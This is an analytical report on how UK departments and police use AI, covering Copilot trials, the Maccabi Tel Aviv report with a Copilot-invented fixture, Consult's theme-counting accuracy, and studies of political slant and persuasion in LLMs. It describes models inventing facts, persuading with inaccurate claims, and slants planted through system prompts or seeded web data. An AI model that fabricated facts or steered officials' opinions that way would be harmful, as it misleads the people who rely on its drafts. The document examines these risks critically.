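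DBT is the only one of the three to have counted people who noticed hallucinations. It asked whether they had come across false or misleading information presented as fact. Of those asked, 22% said yes, 43% said no and 11% were unsure, while most of the rest did not answer. The 22% is a share of people, so it does not show how often Copilot gets things wrong. It could be too low, because someone who believes a false statement will answer no. Reports of hallucinations also varied by task. People who only asked Copilot to improve the tone of an email they had written reported none, probably because it had few facts to add.

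Thomas and Woolgar (2025), in *Discover DBT's M365 Copilot evaluation report*, added that policy and legal staff may find Copilot less useful than others do. The evidence about legal staff is thin because DBT did not interview anyone in a legal role. The evidence about policy staff is stronger. Policy teams in the GDS trial found that Copilot struggled with nuance and conflicting sources. This matters for briefings, which ministers often need because people disagree about an issue.

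DBT found no robust evidence that saving time had made anyone more productive, and colleagues without Copilot had noticed no improvement. But productivity was not a main aim of the study, and DBT collected little data on it. Some people used the time they saved for policy work, and others for training or a walk at lunch.

*Why we need a Scaling State* (Hill, 2026) treated the three studies as the same software producing different results in three departments, and concluded that the way a department introduces a tool matters a great deal. The studies are poor evidence for this conclusion, though it may be true. DBT and DWP were both part of the GDS trial, and DBT warned that its results were not comparable with other departments' results. Most of the disagreement could come from the studies' different ways of counting.

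The three studies agree that most users like Copilot and that it helps more with text than with spreadsheets. It probably saves office workers some time, but nobody has measured how much. The studies tested Copilot as it was in late 2024 and early 2025, so their findings on accuracy and Excel are out of date. It is still hard to find out what people do with the time they save.

### Tools that departments did not provide

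Re:State, a think tank, asked 1,265 civil servants in 2025 whether they used AI at work. About 30% did, and 59% of those, or roughly one in six of everyone surveyed, at least sometimes used tools that their department had not given them. Some may have been following the rules, since a department may allow staff to use a public chatbot for work that is not sensitive. Access to approved tools has grown since, which may have reduced the need for other tools.

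An official who writes a briefing with a private ChatGPT account has to paste or upload the material into it, so unpublished policy may leave the department's systems. The department then has no log of the conversation and no control over which model produced the text. Hill reported that the first chief AI officer of HMRC, the tax authority, had admitted being unable to track what the department was using.

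Part of the trouble is that departments find it hard to buy anything else. Hill pointed out that the government had signed agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but none was on the main lists from which departments buy technology. Developers can use some of these companies' models through existing cloud contracts, but departments' buyers are often unsure whether this is allowed. Re:State published its proposals with support from Accenture, a consultancy that earns money by helping organisations adopt AI. This is a reason to be cautious about the proposals, but not about the survey.

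Other officials have an approved tool but limit their use of it. Some DBT users confused the free Copilot with the paid one, and used it less because they were unsure what information they could enter. Others had not read the security guidance or thought it did not apply to their role.

### The official guidance

In February 2025 the government published the AI Playbook, a guide that gives civil servants ten principles for using AI. They include knowing its limits, using it securely and keeping meaningful human control at the right stages. The AI Knowledge Hub, an online collection of guidance, has since replaced the Playbook.

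Departments add their own rules. DBT requires human review and holds whoever uses an AI tool accountable for the accuracy of the work, as Dearden told Parliament. The department also has a standard disclaimer for AI-assisted work. None of the people it interviewed about Copilot mentioned the disclaimer, although some of those it watched at work added it. Users generally said they checked Copilot's output, but some admitted to being less thorough when they did not plan to share it. Private notes often end up in papers for other people, however.

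In late September 2026 the government published guidance telling civil servants to save energy and money by using AI only when they needed it. It recommended using as few prompts as possible, keeping them short, and choosing lighter models, such as GPT Instant instead of GPT Thinking. It also told staff they did not need to thank a chatbot. Within about a week, Narayan, by then the minister for AI, had ordered a change because he thought the advice did not reflect the government's wish for wider use of AI. Koopman (2026), in *AI minister updates guidance after 'don’t thank ChatGPT' advice to civil servants*, reported that the new version concentrates on responsible use. Officials must check what AI produces for mistakes and bias, protect sensitive information and use the systems their department provides.

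The change probably helps accuracy in one way, because a light model can reword an email well enough but is more likely to make mistakes when reconciling two versions of an impact assessment. But the old guidance asked staff to consider whether a search engine or a spreadsheet could do the job instead. Energy use aside, this was sensible advice, because someone who looks up a fact in its original source doesn't have to worry about whether a model made it up.

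### The football match that never took place

The best-documented British case of a hallucination in an official document comes from the police rather than a government department. Aston Villa were due to play the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham on 6 November 2025. On 16 October the city's safety advisory group, which West Midlands Police had briefed, advised Villa not to sell tickets to the visiting fans. This caused a public outcry, and the group's chair asked the police to set out their evidence in writing so that the group could reconsider the matter at a meeting on 24 October.

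The police report stated that Maccabi's most recent match in the UK had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023. That match never took place. West Ham played the Greek club Olympiacos in a European game that evening. Because the club and date were real, the false claim looked like something a person had looked up.

The main account of how this happened is a letter to the home secretary from Sir Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary. Cooke (2026) wrote in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* that the force had used Copilot to search for information, and that one person his inspectors interviewed had called the result "an AI hallucination". The force's intelligence unit was responsible for validating such material, but some of what went into the report had bypassed it. The officer in charge of intelligence for the match had no part in preparing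 the report. A senior commander wrote it, and the most senior level of the force approved it.

Requiring a human to review AI output would therefore not have been enough. Several people had the chance to review this report, and any of them could have found the mistake quickly by checking a list of fixtures. Cooke also concluded that confirmation bias had affected the force's assessment of Maccabi's fans. People are less likely to check a statement, including one from a chatbot, when it seems to support what they already believe.

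Journalists began to question the report in November 2025, when the Sunday Times compared its account of disorder at an earlier Maccabi match in Amsterdam with the Dutch police's recollection. The press also reported that the West Ham match had never happened. It took longer to establish the cause. Craig Guildford, the chief constable, told both the inspectors and, on 6 January 2026, the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee that the force had not used AI to prepare the report. Another person from the force told the inspectors that AI had been used. The following week Guildford apologised to the MPs and wrote that the mistake "arose as a result of a use of Microsoft Copilot", according to The Guardian's *West Midlands police chief apologises after AI error* (2026).

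Nobody has published evidence that Guildford knew his denial was false. If he did not know, the case shows how easily the head of an organisation can give Parliament a wrong answer about AI.

Some coverage went too far in blaming Copilot for the ban. Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error*, for example, put the error "behind" the decision in its headline. But the advisory group had advised against selling tickets on 16 October, before the police told it about the invented match in their report of 24 October. That report had other serious faults, which Cooke did not attribute to AI. For instance, it accused Maccabi fans of throwing members of the public into a river, but the Dutch police said the only person thrown into the water was a Maccabi supporter. Cooke did think the false information would have been in the commanders' minds when they decided what to recommend.

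The Home Affairs Committee later found that Copilot had played a larger part than this. Its report, *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), drew on confidential evidence that more of the force's inaccurate claims had come from the tool, according to Harris's *Inaccurate evidence from AI tool led to police pursuing ban* (2026). The committee also criticised the force for failing to carry out "even basic due diligence", LBC reported. By then the affair had forced Guildford out of his job. Dame Karen Bradley, who chairs the committee, presented the findings to the Commons on 26 February, as recorded in Hansard's *Maccabi Tel Aviv Fan Ban* (2026). The police watchdog, the Independent Office for Police Conduct (2026), opened an investigation into officers, staff and the former chief constable, and wrote to the committee about it in August.

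## AI that reads consultations, statutes and spending bids

Other government tools read material in bulk, such as the replies to a large consultation or the whole statute book, instead of drafting documents. Ministers may still decide what to add to a law or remove from it partly because of what a model found and counted.

### How Consult sorts replies

Officials have traditionally analysed a consultation by reading some of the replies, agreeing on a list of themes, and then marking which themes each reply contains. Some departments pay consultants up to £100,000 per consultation to do this. i.AI built Consult to do most of the work with an LLM, which in May 2025 was OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to DSIT's transparency record.

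Consult first adds background to each consultation question to give the model context. It labels each answer as for or against the proposal, groups the answers by label and divides them into batches. The model lists the themes in each batch. Further prompts merge the lists, remove duplicates and reword the themes in neutral terms, so that "the fee is too high" might become "level of the fee". Finally, the model goes through the answers again and tags each one with the themes it contains.

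Officials can add, merge, split or rename themes before the final stage. Afterwards, they can compare an answer with the themes Consult has assigned to it and change the selection.

The list of themes matters most, because a point that is not on it can easily be lost. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) studied the first live use of the tool, on a Scottish consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Consult marked an answer as containing some "other" theme 47 times, while the officials who reviewed its work did so 793 times. Some of the 793 were mistakes, or negative replies that the officials could not put elsewhere, but others were real points missing from the list. The officials later said most of the missing themes had been on a longer list that Consult had condensed.

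Even a good list can hide an important reply. Suppose 5,000 people respond to a consultation on the invented food stalls bill, and one festival organiser points out that another act already exempts stalls at registered festivals. Consult would probably label the reply "exemptions", as it would hundreds of others. A tired official might do the same, but would at least have read it. Someone who sees only the totals would not see the organiser's point.

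### How well it agrees with people

i.AI measures agreement with a number called the F1 score, which combines two others. Precision is the share of Consult's themes that the reviewer also chose, and recall is the share of the reviewer's themes that Consult found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If a reviewer thinks an answer is about the fee and school fairs, but Consult ticks only the fee, precision is 1 and recall is 0.5. The F1 score is then 2 × 1 × 0.5 ÷ 1.5, or about 0.67. i.AI calculates this score for each answer and averages the results, so an average of 0.76 does not mean that Consult got 76% of answers right.

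| Consultation | Answers where reviewers changed nothing | F1: Consult and a reviewer | F1: two reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic procedures, Scotland | 60% | 0.76 | Not measured |
| Water | Not given | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Disability benefits, main check | 73% | 0.816 | 0.710 |
| Disability benefits, after the consultation closed | 73% | 0.849 | Not measured |
| Disability benefits, campaign replies, first check | Not given | About 0.46 and 0.42 | About 0.48 |
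| Disability benefits, campaign replies, second check | Not given | About 0.86 | Not measured |

The water scores come from a UK government press release, *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*. The disability benefits scores come from the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), the largest of these studies, in which 125 people checked nearly 88,000 answers. It concluded that Consult agreed with the reviewers more than the reviewers agreed with each other. It also found that reviewers corrected Consult about equally often for disabled and non-disabled respondents.

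The first conclusion is weaker than it sounds because both reviewers started from the themes that Consult had already ticked. When two people correct the same draft separately, each corrected version is usually closer to the draft than to the other person's version. The comparison still has some value, because if Consult had made many obvious mistakes, both reviewers would have corrected them in the same way and ended up closer to each other than to Consult. But the two scores also come from different stages of the study, and policy experts gave further feedback on the themes in between.

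An earlier, much smaller test in November 2024 seems fairer because two policy advisers apparently chose themes for themselves. Consult matched a senior colleague's choices 62% of the time, compared with 70 to 73% for the advisers. i.AI has since improved the tool and may well have closed the gap, but studies in which people correct the themes Consult has chosen are a poor way to check.

Consult's score on the campaign replies rose from under 0.5 to about 0.86 between the first and second checks. i.AI called the results encouraging but did not explain the rise.

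i.AI argues that the order of the themes matters more to policymakers than the exact counts, and that the reviewers' changes hardly affected the order. In Scotland this was only partly true. On the question that Makinson and colleagues chose as an illustration, Consult put theme A first with 318 mentions and theme B second with 277. After the officials' corrections, B was first with 329 and A had 250. The evaluation describes the top three as unchanged, which is correct only if their order doesn't matter. In four of the six questions, one theme moved four or five places.

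### The water review

The best-known use of Consult was for the Independent Water Commission, which reviewed the regulation of water companies in England and Wales in 2025. According to the government, the tool sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, and experts then needed 22 hours to check the results. That works out at:

£240 ÷ 50,000 = 0.48p per response

22 hours × 3,600 ÷ 50,000 = 1.6 seconds of expert time per response

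Nobody can read a response in 1.6 seconds, so the experts cannot have checked them all. The Independent Water Commission (2025) said it had compared Consult's output with human reviewers' work on a sample, but did not give the sample's size. In the Scottish and disability benefits studies, the median check took about 20 seconds. At that speed, the experts could make about 4,000 checks in 22 hours, and probably fewer, because long answers take much longer than the median.

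Policy experts individually read the long submissions from water companies, regulators, charities and others that did not follow the questionnaire. This was sensible, since those submissions probably contained most of the technical evidence. But it meant that members of the public who filled in the form could not count on a human reading their responses, as regulators could. In Scotland, by contrast, staff reviewed all 2,000 responses themselves, according to PublicTechnology's *AI tool for collating consultation responses shows well in first major test* (2025).

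The government also announced that Consult had agreed with at least one of two expert groups 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. But matching either of two groups is easier than matching a particular one. If agreement means choosing identical themes, a third human group that agreed with each of the others 55% of the time could have matched at least one of them up to 78% of the time. Most of Consult's apparent advantage could therefore come from how agreement was counted. The F1 scores are a better comparison, and the gap between them is modest.

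The press release said Consult had helped speed up the decision to abolish Ofwat, the water regulator. Consult may have saved the commission's staff weeks of sorting, but the theme counts did not determine the result. Nationalisation was the most common theme in the written answers to several questions, but the government had ruled it out before the review began.

i.AI has published Consult's code, so outsiders could repeat the analysis if they had the submissions. Hardy (2025), in *Independent Water Commission*, told Parliament that it was up to the commission whether to publish them.

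The government hopes Consult could save 75,000 working days a year across all consultations. That is roughly all the time officials would need to analyse 23 million answers by hand, according to the Incubator for AI's *Consult*. Spending just 20 seconds checking each answer would take about 17,000 days, so the full saving is possible only if people check almost nothing.

Opinion researchers routinely rely on samples, but a department has to consider consultation responses conscientiously. DSIT acknowledged legal concerns about how to use AI while making sure that all responses are "appropriately read and considered". For now the question affects few consultations. In September 2026 i.AI was testing Consult on a small number of live consultations and accepting no more, with a wider launch planned for 2027, according to the Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*.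 The Department for Transport developed a separate tool with the Alan Turing Institute, a research institute for AI. The tool had analysed 200,000 responses by the time of the department's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool CAT evaluation*.

### Flooding a consultation

Four campaigns accounted for 48,345 of the 50,114 responses to the water review. Nothing suggests that AI wrote the campaign responses, and campaigners have organised mass replies for decades. The campaigns had a large effect on the totals. For example, one joint campaign supplied 13,268 of the 14,756 answers on who should decide the priorities for the water system, according to the Independent Water Commission.

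One campaign, by the charity WildFish, sent 970 responses based on a single template, and the commission considered them separately. An LLM could have written 970 different letters making the same argument, and officials would have struggled to tell them from letters people had written independently. A tool that counts themes would then count the argument 970 times. Far fewer letters could change the ranking of themes in a small consultation. In the Scottish example, 80 extra replies mentioning theme A would have returned it to first place.

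Chris Schmitz, a researcher at the Hertie School in Berlin, told Stokel-Walker that AI could quickly undermine the legitimacy of public consent, and pointed out that a British tool already helps people object to planning applications. Stokel-Walker added that foreign states could flood consultations too. Schmitz proposes letting each citizen say one thing. This would limit how much each person could send, but the government would have to verify who was replying, which might put off some of the people it wants to hear from. The government could also give less weight to the number of replies, since a consultation is not a vote, but that would make Consult's totals less useful.

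Ruth Fox, the director of the Hansard Society, which studies Parliament, agreed that officials were aware of the risks. She told Stokel-Walker that people still had to check whether the themes and sentiment were accurate, and she called for rules on what officials must declare about their use of AI, and when. A government spokesperson told the magazine that AI saves time on routine tasks and that guidelines and audits ensure responsible use, which does not answer her point about disclosure. The water commission rightly disclosed its use of Consult, but readers also need to know how many answers people checked. The government also lacks a complete list of the AI tools in use. Ian Murray, then a DSIT minister, told MPs in February 2026 that there is no single mandatory system for counting them all, according to Parallel Parliament.

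### Looking for duties in the statute book

Consult makes consultations cheaper, and DSIT thought it might lead departments to hold more of them. Ministers have since used another AI tool to try to reduce the number of consultations. Many acts require a minister to consult before doing something, such as changing a licence fee, or to publish regular reports. In *Ministers rip up consultation culture*, published in March 2026, the government promised to use AI to find "disproportionate" duties to consult or report.

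The Cabinet Office and No 10 built the tool. A minister explained in Parallel Parliament that it uses LLMs to find each duty to consult, the department responsible and the circumstances in which it applies. A pilot found 131 such duties in ten pieces of primary legislation.

The tool does not decide which duties are disproportionate. Lord Hermer, the attorney general, told peers on 1 June 2026 that it does not indicate whether a duty is useful or unnecessary, according to Parallel Parliament. Thomas-Symonds (2026), in *Public Consultation*, had already told MPs that ministers would make the decisions. Neither minister mentioned Lex, which searches much of the same law.

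Hermer also told peers that the tool had performed "with very high accuracy" on a small data set. He gave no figure, and accuracy can be misleading when a tool is searching for something rare. If 20 out of 1,000 sections contain a duty to consult, a tool that finds none of them is still right about the other 980, which makes it 98% accurate.

Precision and recall would be more informative here too. If precision is low, many of the sections the tool flags contain no duty to consult, perhaps because they say only that a minister "may" consult. A lawyer can remove these by reading the list. If recall is low, the tool misses duties, and a lawyer can find them only by reading the sections it did not flag. Some duties would be easy to miss because the act says "after seeking the views of" instead of "consult", or because one act applies a duty from another.

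The size of the test also matters. If it contained 50 duties and the tool found them all, the true miss rate could still plausibly be as high as 6%, by a statistical rule of thumb that divides three by the number of cases. The tool had found around 7,000 consultation duties by September 2026, so at that rate it would have missed more than 400.

The effect of these errors depends on how ministers use the list. If they use it only to find candidates for repeal, a duty that the tool missed stays in force. But if officials treat the list as complete, they may skip a consultation that the law requires, and a court could quash the resulting regulations. A mistake about when a duty applies could be worse, because ministers might ask Parliament to repeal a protection without realising who it protects.

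Outsiders could easily check the pilot, since it covered only ten acts and acts are public. But Thomas-Symonds told MPs in June that the government had no plans to publish the list of 131 duties.

The government has since applied the tool to the wider statute book, and Hermer expected every department to use it unless it had a good reason not to, according to Parallel Parliament. In September the first secretary of state, Louise Haigh, wrote to ministers with the chancellor and the attorney general. Departments are now supposed to consult only for a clear reason, and a central team tries to keep new consultation duties out of bills. The AI had only found duties to consult, but a reader could easily conclude that it had found 7,000 needless ones, because the UK government's announcement, *‘Box-ticking’ consultations scrapped to speed up delivery*, gave that figure in the middle of a complaint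 about needless process.

Ministers cannot cancel a duty in an act by sending a letter. They can stop consultations that departments hold by choice, but ending the others requires a change in the law. In April Thomas-Symonds would not say whether that would require primary legislation, because the government was still considering all options. The September announcement did not identify any duty that ministers had decided to repeal, or give the number of the 7,000 that they thought unnecessary.

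Spotlight on Corruption's *The government’s plans for consultations could threaten public trust in politics* (2026) objected to the policy itself, so a more accurate tool would not resolve the objection. It argued that ministers should make consultations more worthwhile instead of making them harder to require.

### The 2025 Spending Review

Dunn reported that the Treasury had used AI to analyse departments' funding bids in the June 2025 Spending Review, which set their budgets for several years. He concluded that foreign software now helps determine how much the government spends on housing, schools, hospitals and border control.

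Official evidence that the Treasury used AI to read spending bids is thin. In January 2025 the Treasury minister James Murray told Parliament about three of the department's tools: HMT-GPT; a system for sorting emails; and Hawkeye, which combines economic data for analysts. He added that the Treasury was "also adopting this modern, digital approach for the upcoming Spending Review", according to Parallel Parliament. He did not mention bids, and he was describing a plan five months before the review came out.

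In a newspaper column the following month, *Treasury has turned to AI in its bid to balance the books*, Grice (2025) described something quite different, a "game" in which cabinet ministers raised or cut departments' budgets on a screen. If they spent too much, the screen flashed red and showed how far income tax would have to rise. Grice called this an AI tool, but its basic function needs only arithmetic, and a program like this could work without reading any bids.

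The Treasury may also have used an LLM to summarise bids, since it had one and officials had to get through long documents quickly. But people examined the bids too. The Office for Value for Money, a temporary Treasury unit with about 15 officials, scrutinised investment proposals, according to HM Treasury. The Treasury and GDS were to jointly advise a group of ministers on departments' digital spending submissions, according to HM Treasury's *Performance Review of Digital Spend*. Darren Jones, then the chief secretary to the Treasury, told the Treasury Committee that the government began the broader process with the prime minister's priorities, discussed them in cross-departmental boards and then negotiated with each department (*Oral evidence*, 2025).

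An LLM could have had a small or a large influence on that process, depending on what officials used it for. A summary might leave out a department's best argument, but the official negotiating with the department would probably hear it anyway. A score that ranked the bids would matter more, because it could determine which ones officials considered seriously. The Tony Blair Institute's *Reimagining the Spending Review* recommends automatic analysis and scoring of bids, but this is a proposal, not evidence that the Treasury did so in 2025. Dunn does not say which model the Treasury used or what officials asked it to do, and the Treasury does not appear to have explained this either. Departments' bids are normally confidential, so outsiders cannot compare them with a model's output.

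## Whether foreign-built models can influence what officials write

Dunn objected to the Spending Review mainly because of who makes the software. He fears that power is passing to the American and Chinese companies behind the leading models, and to the states that regulate them. Someone who had been involved at the highest level in the government's use of AI told Dunn that engineers, rich owners and politicians were already fighting over the models' output, and called the fight "a war".

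A foreign-built model can affect British policy only if it favours some political views, those views get into official drafts, and officials let them through. Suppose a chatbot drafts the minister's briefing on the invented food stalls bill. It calls the licence "red tape" and always lists traders' costs ahead of food poisoning. If the official doesn't notice, the minister reads a case for deregulation that nobody in the department decided to make.

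### How a model could acquire a slant

The simplest way for a model's owner to influence what it writes is to give it instructions. A chatbot works from a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the software adds to each conversation and users normally don't see. Dunn quotes one for Grok, the model owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, with the instruction to "avoid giving any answers that are woke". An owner can change a system prompt overnight without retraining the model, but only in software that the owner runs. When a department builds its own tool on someone else's model, as i.AI did with Redbox, the department can write the instructions. Officials who use Copilot depend much more on Microsoft's instructions.

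Developers can also build in a slant during training, and governments can push them to. Chinese rules require AI services such as DeepSeek to uphold "core socialist values". Dunn reports that British businesses, including high-street banks, use DeepSeek, but does not say that any government department does. In the US, Donald Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which is about the models that American agencies buy. Dunn thinks it will put the administration's principles behind every answer a chatbot gives, but it would affect British officials only if companies changed the models they sell to everyone.

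Outsiders may be able to influence a model too. Developers train models on far more web text than anyone could check, so someone could create thousands of websites that repeat a claim to try to get it into the training data. Dunn says this is cheap, and that it is effectively impossible to detect because companies don't disclose what they train on. He cites an October 2025 test by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation. Its researchers asked four popular chatbots hundreds of questions in five languages about Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Nearly a fifth of the answers cited Russian state media or sources attributed to Russian intelligence.

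That result is worrying, but it is poor evidence of seeded training data. A chatbot that cites a web page has usually found it through a search, so the weakness was probably in the search. The figure also counts citations, not false statements, and an answer about the Russian government's position could reasonably cite Russian state television. Most organisations in the 2024 Copilot trial kept internet search switched off, so their staff would not have met these sources through Copilot, though an official could have met them by asking a public chatbot for background on the war.

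Two of Dunn's other examples are weaker. In January 2026 ChatGPT told a Wired reporter that the US had not invaded Venezuela, just after American forces had gone in. A model that was trained before an event and doesn't search the news will often deny that it happened, so the error more likely came from missing information than from political bias. Google's AI summary described Joe Biden's cognitive problems but offered nothing when Dunn searched for "Trump dementia". That could be political bias or just caution about a sitting president, and Dunn admits that such results vary. A missing answer can still matter, though. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), a study of the Swedish election, points out that a model may discuss a policy but refuse to write a short persuasive post about it, which changes what people can use it to write.

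### Tests of political slant

Researchers usually measure slant with political questionnaires, on which most models come out left of centre. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, tested whether this predicts how they judge real policies. He first gave 66 models a survey that Swiss parliamentary candidates fill in, and compared their answers with those of 184 elected members. "No" counts as 0, "rather no" as 25, "rather yes" as 75 and "yes" as 100. The agreement between a model and a party is

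agreement = 100 × (1 − average of (model's answer − member's answer)² ÷ 100²)

If a model answers "rather yes" and a member answers "rather no", their answers are 50 points apart, and their agreement on that question is 100 × (1 − 2,500 ÷ 10,000) = 75. The models generally agreed most with the left and least with the right.

Barmettler then gave nine leading models the official booklets for 48 national referendums and told them to vote. Google's model refused nearly every time. Most of the other eight now agreed most with parties of the centre and centre-right, and a model's position on the survey did not predict its votes. Scoring explains part of the drop in agreement with the left, because the mild disagreement that scored 75 on the survey scores zero in a yes-or-no vote. The models' training data may also have included some of the results, which would make the models look closer to the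 political mainstream than they are.

A model's country of origin did not predict its position on the survey. This counts against the simplest version of Dunn's argument, that American models spread American politics and Chinese models Chinese politics. But neither the American nor the Chinese government has much reason to care about Swiss healthcare or farming. A briefing on Taiwan, or on a trade dispute with the US, would be a better test. Barmettler cites other research in which Chinese models favoured centralised government and Western ones favoured liberal democracy.

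Some models voted against most proposals, whether progressive or conservative. Grok voted no in 45 of the 48 referendums and Mistral in 40. Mistral is the French model that Dunn cites as proof that a European country can build its own. An official who asked either model to weigh up options might be steered consistently towards doing nothing, which is a political effect even if it favours no party.

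*Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) tested models on the memoranda that explain Romanian bills, a task close to writing explanatory notes. It concluded that invented content was a greater risk than a stable ideological lean, and this may be true of other official documents too.

### How persuasive chatbots are

Dunn thinks a slant would matter because developers build LLMs "not to calculate, but to convince". He relies on experiments reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). Several of the researchers, including Hackenburg, worked at the UK AI Security Institute, so this is partly the government's own research.

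Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale, then rated them again. In between, most of them discussed an issue for an average of nine minutes with one of 19 models, which researchers had told to argue for a particular side. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

People who talked to the March 2025 version of GPT-4o ended up 11.8 points closer to its side than the control group did. The difference was 10.5 points for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for Grok-3. In an earlier round with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later.

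Officials are more likely to read a model's text than to debate with it, so the results for written messages may be more relevant. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion by 2.94 points, or 41%, more than a 200-word message from the same model. The message therefore moved opinion by about 7.2 points (2.94 ÷ 0.41).

Models persuaded best when they packed in facts and evidence. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than a point. But the extra facts were often wrong. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to concentrate on information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. They also estimated what would happen with the most persuasive combination of settings. A conversation would contain 22.1 checkable claims, of which 29.7% would be inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% on average:

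22.1 × 0.297 = 6.6 inaccurate claims

5.6 × 0.160 = 0.9 inaccurate claims

Dunn suggests that either models learn that false claims persuade better, or they run out of true ones. The experiments favour the second explanation. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make facts up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

The models in these experiments were instructed to persuade. Anyone who controls a chatbot's instructions, including a hostile supplier, could have it do the same, but the experiments do not show that Copilot argues for a position when an official asks it for a summary.

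Suspicion of a model offers some protection against its influence, but can also make people less receptive to accurate information. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. A warning that ChatGPT was biased against their party reduced its persuasive effect by 28%, and people who saw the warning argued back more. But ChatGPT was defending the consensus among economists, so the warning left people further from the expert view. An official who distrusted every foreign model might reject good advice in the same way.

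### Writing with a slanted assistant

Co-writing experiments are closer to an official's work because the participants are writing a text of their own. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an early experiment by Maurice Jakesch, then at Cornell University, who asked more than 1,500 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. They were twice as likely as people without it to write a paragraph that agreed with the assistant, and more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

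Sterling Williams-Ceci, also of Cornell, and colleagues followed this up in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, a study of 2,582 people that covered subjects including the death penalty and genetically modified organisms. Participants' attitudes moved towards the assistant's by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, according to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. Even people who accepted none of the suggested words shifted, so an official who rejected every suggestion could still write a slightly different briefing.

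Neither warning people beforehand nor telling them afterwards made a difference. Most thought the suggestions were "reasonable and balanced", The Transmitter reported. The American experiment may have had a different result because people who know a chatbot is arguing with them can argue back, which is harder to do when it only suggests how to finish a sentence.

The researchers in these studies chose the assistants' slant, and commercial assistants are usually less one-sided. *Reactive Writers* (2026), which analysed 1,291 writing sessions with an opinionated assistant, argues that the two differ only in degree, because any assistant has to choose which examples and arguments to suggest.

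The evidence on whether a model's bias passes into people's writing is also mixed. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which politically biased models changed how people divided resources, a task similar to a spending review. But it also cites an experiment in which people kept writing stereotypical stories when the model's suggestions went against the stereotype, so a model does not simply replace the biases writers already have.

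Ordinary assistants can distort a text without favouring either side. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs on political questions. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another version, based on the person's score, bullet points or full paragraph. The researchers asked participants to edit this version until it reflected their opinion. Participants changed it only 23% of the time, usually very little, and preferred it to their own paragraph in 63% of cases.

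Other participants rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI had written some of them. The AI versions made the writers seem 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident, out of 100. In a submission to a minister, the extra confidence may do more harm. If a draft confidently states that licences prevent food poisoning, the minister may not ask about the evidence, even if there is little of it.

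The American and Chinese models distorted the writing to almost exactly the same extent, and never in clearly opposite directions. The distortion therefore doesn't depend on who controls the model, and changing supplier would not have removed it. Telling the model to preserve the writer's position didn't reliably help either. The distortion was roughly half as large when people supplied a full paragraph as when they supplied only a score. An official who writes a draft and asks the model to tidy it up is probably safer than one who asks for a draft from a few notes.

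### Whether officials would be harder to influence

These experiments used members of the public, and no one appears to have run one with civil servants. The effects would probably be smaller in a government department. An official's briefing sets out the minister's policy and the evidence for it rather than a personal opinion, and the official can check the draft against documents. Colleagues also read the draft, and the minister is well placed to notice advice that reflects opposing political views. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that people may edit more carefully when their job is at stake, but call human review "at best a weak safeguard".

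Scientific peer review is a rough comparison, because experts write assessments that others weigh before deciding. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned reviewers at ICML, a large machine learning conference, to a policy that either banned or allowed LLMs. The policy made almost no difference to the share of papers accepted (27.0% in one group and 26.5% in the other). But nobody had slanted the models, and 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban admitted using one anyway, which makes the two groups harder to compare.

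Reviewers catch visible mistakes most easily, but the police report on Maccabi fans showed that they can miss even those. A slant is harder to catch because it may consist of what the draft leaves out. The reviewer of the food stalls briefing would have to think of the food poisoning cases unprompted.

Repetition also matters more in a department than in an experiment, because a department that uses one model for everything gets the same political lean in every draft. Officials have political leanings too, but these differ, and people argue about them. Reviewers may also rely on the same model. If an official drafts a paper with Copilot and the minister's private secretary reads Copilot's summary of it, the model may play down the same objection twice. This is the most convincing part of Dunn's argument, and it holds even if nobody in Washington or Beijing intends this effect.

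Officials can also use models to counter bias. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026), which rates drafting as perhaps the models' greatest strength in policymaking, suggests asking them to question officials' own interpretations. An official could ask a model, preferably not the one used for drafting, for the best case against a finished briefing.

### Other suppliers and government servers

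Using several suppliers would give some protection if one company deliberately changed its model. If that model began to play down the drawbacks of a trade deal with the US, an official who gave another model the same papers could see the difference. Using several suppliers would protect much less against a lean that most models share. On Barmettler's survey, the leading models he compared agreed with one another more closely than Swiss politicians did with members of their own party.

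Another option is an open-weight model, whose developer publishes its internal numbers so that anyone can run it. A department that ran one on its own servers could keep unpublished papers in the building. No company could switch the model off or change its instructions without the department knowing. But the model would keep any slant from its training, and it could still be foreign-built. The two open models in Barmettler's referendum test were American and Chinese.

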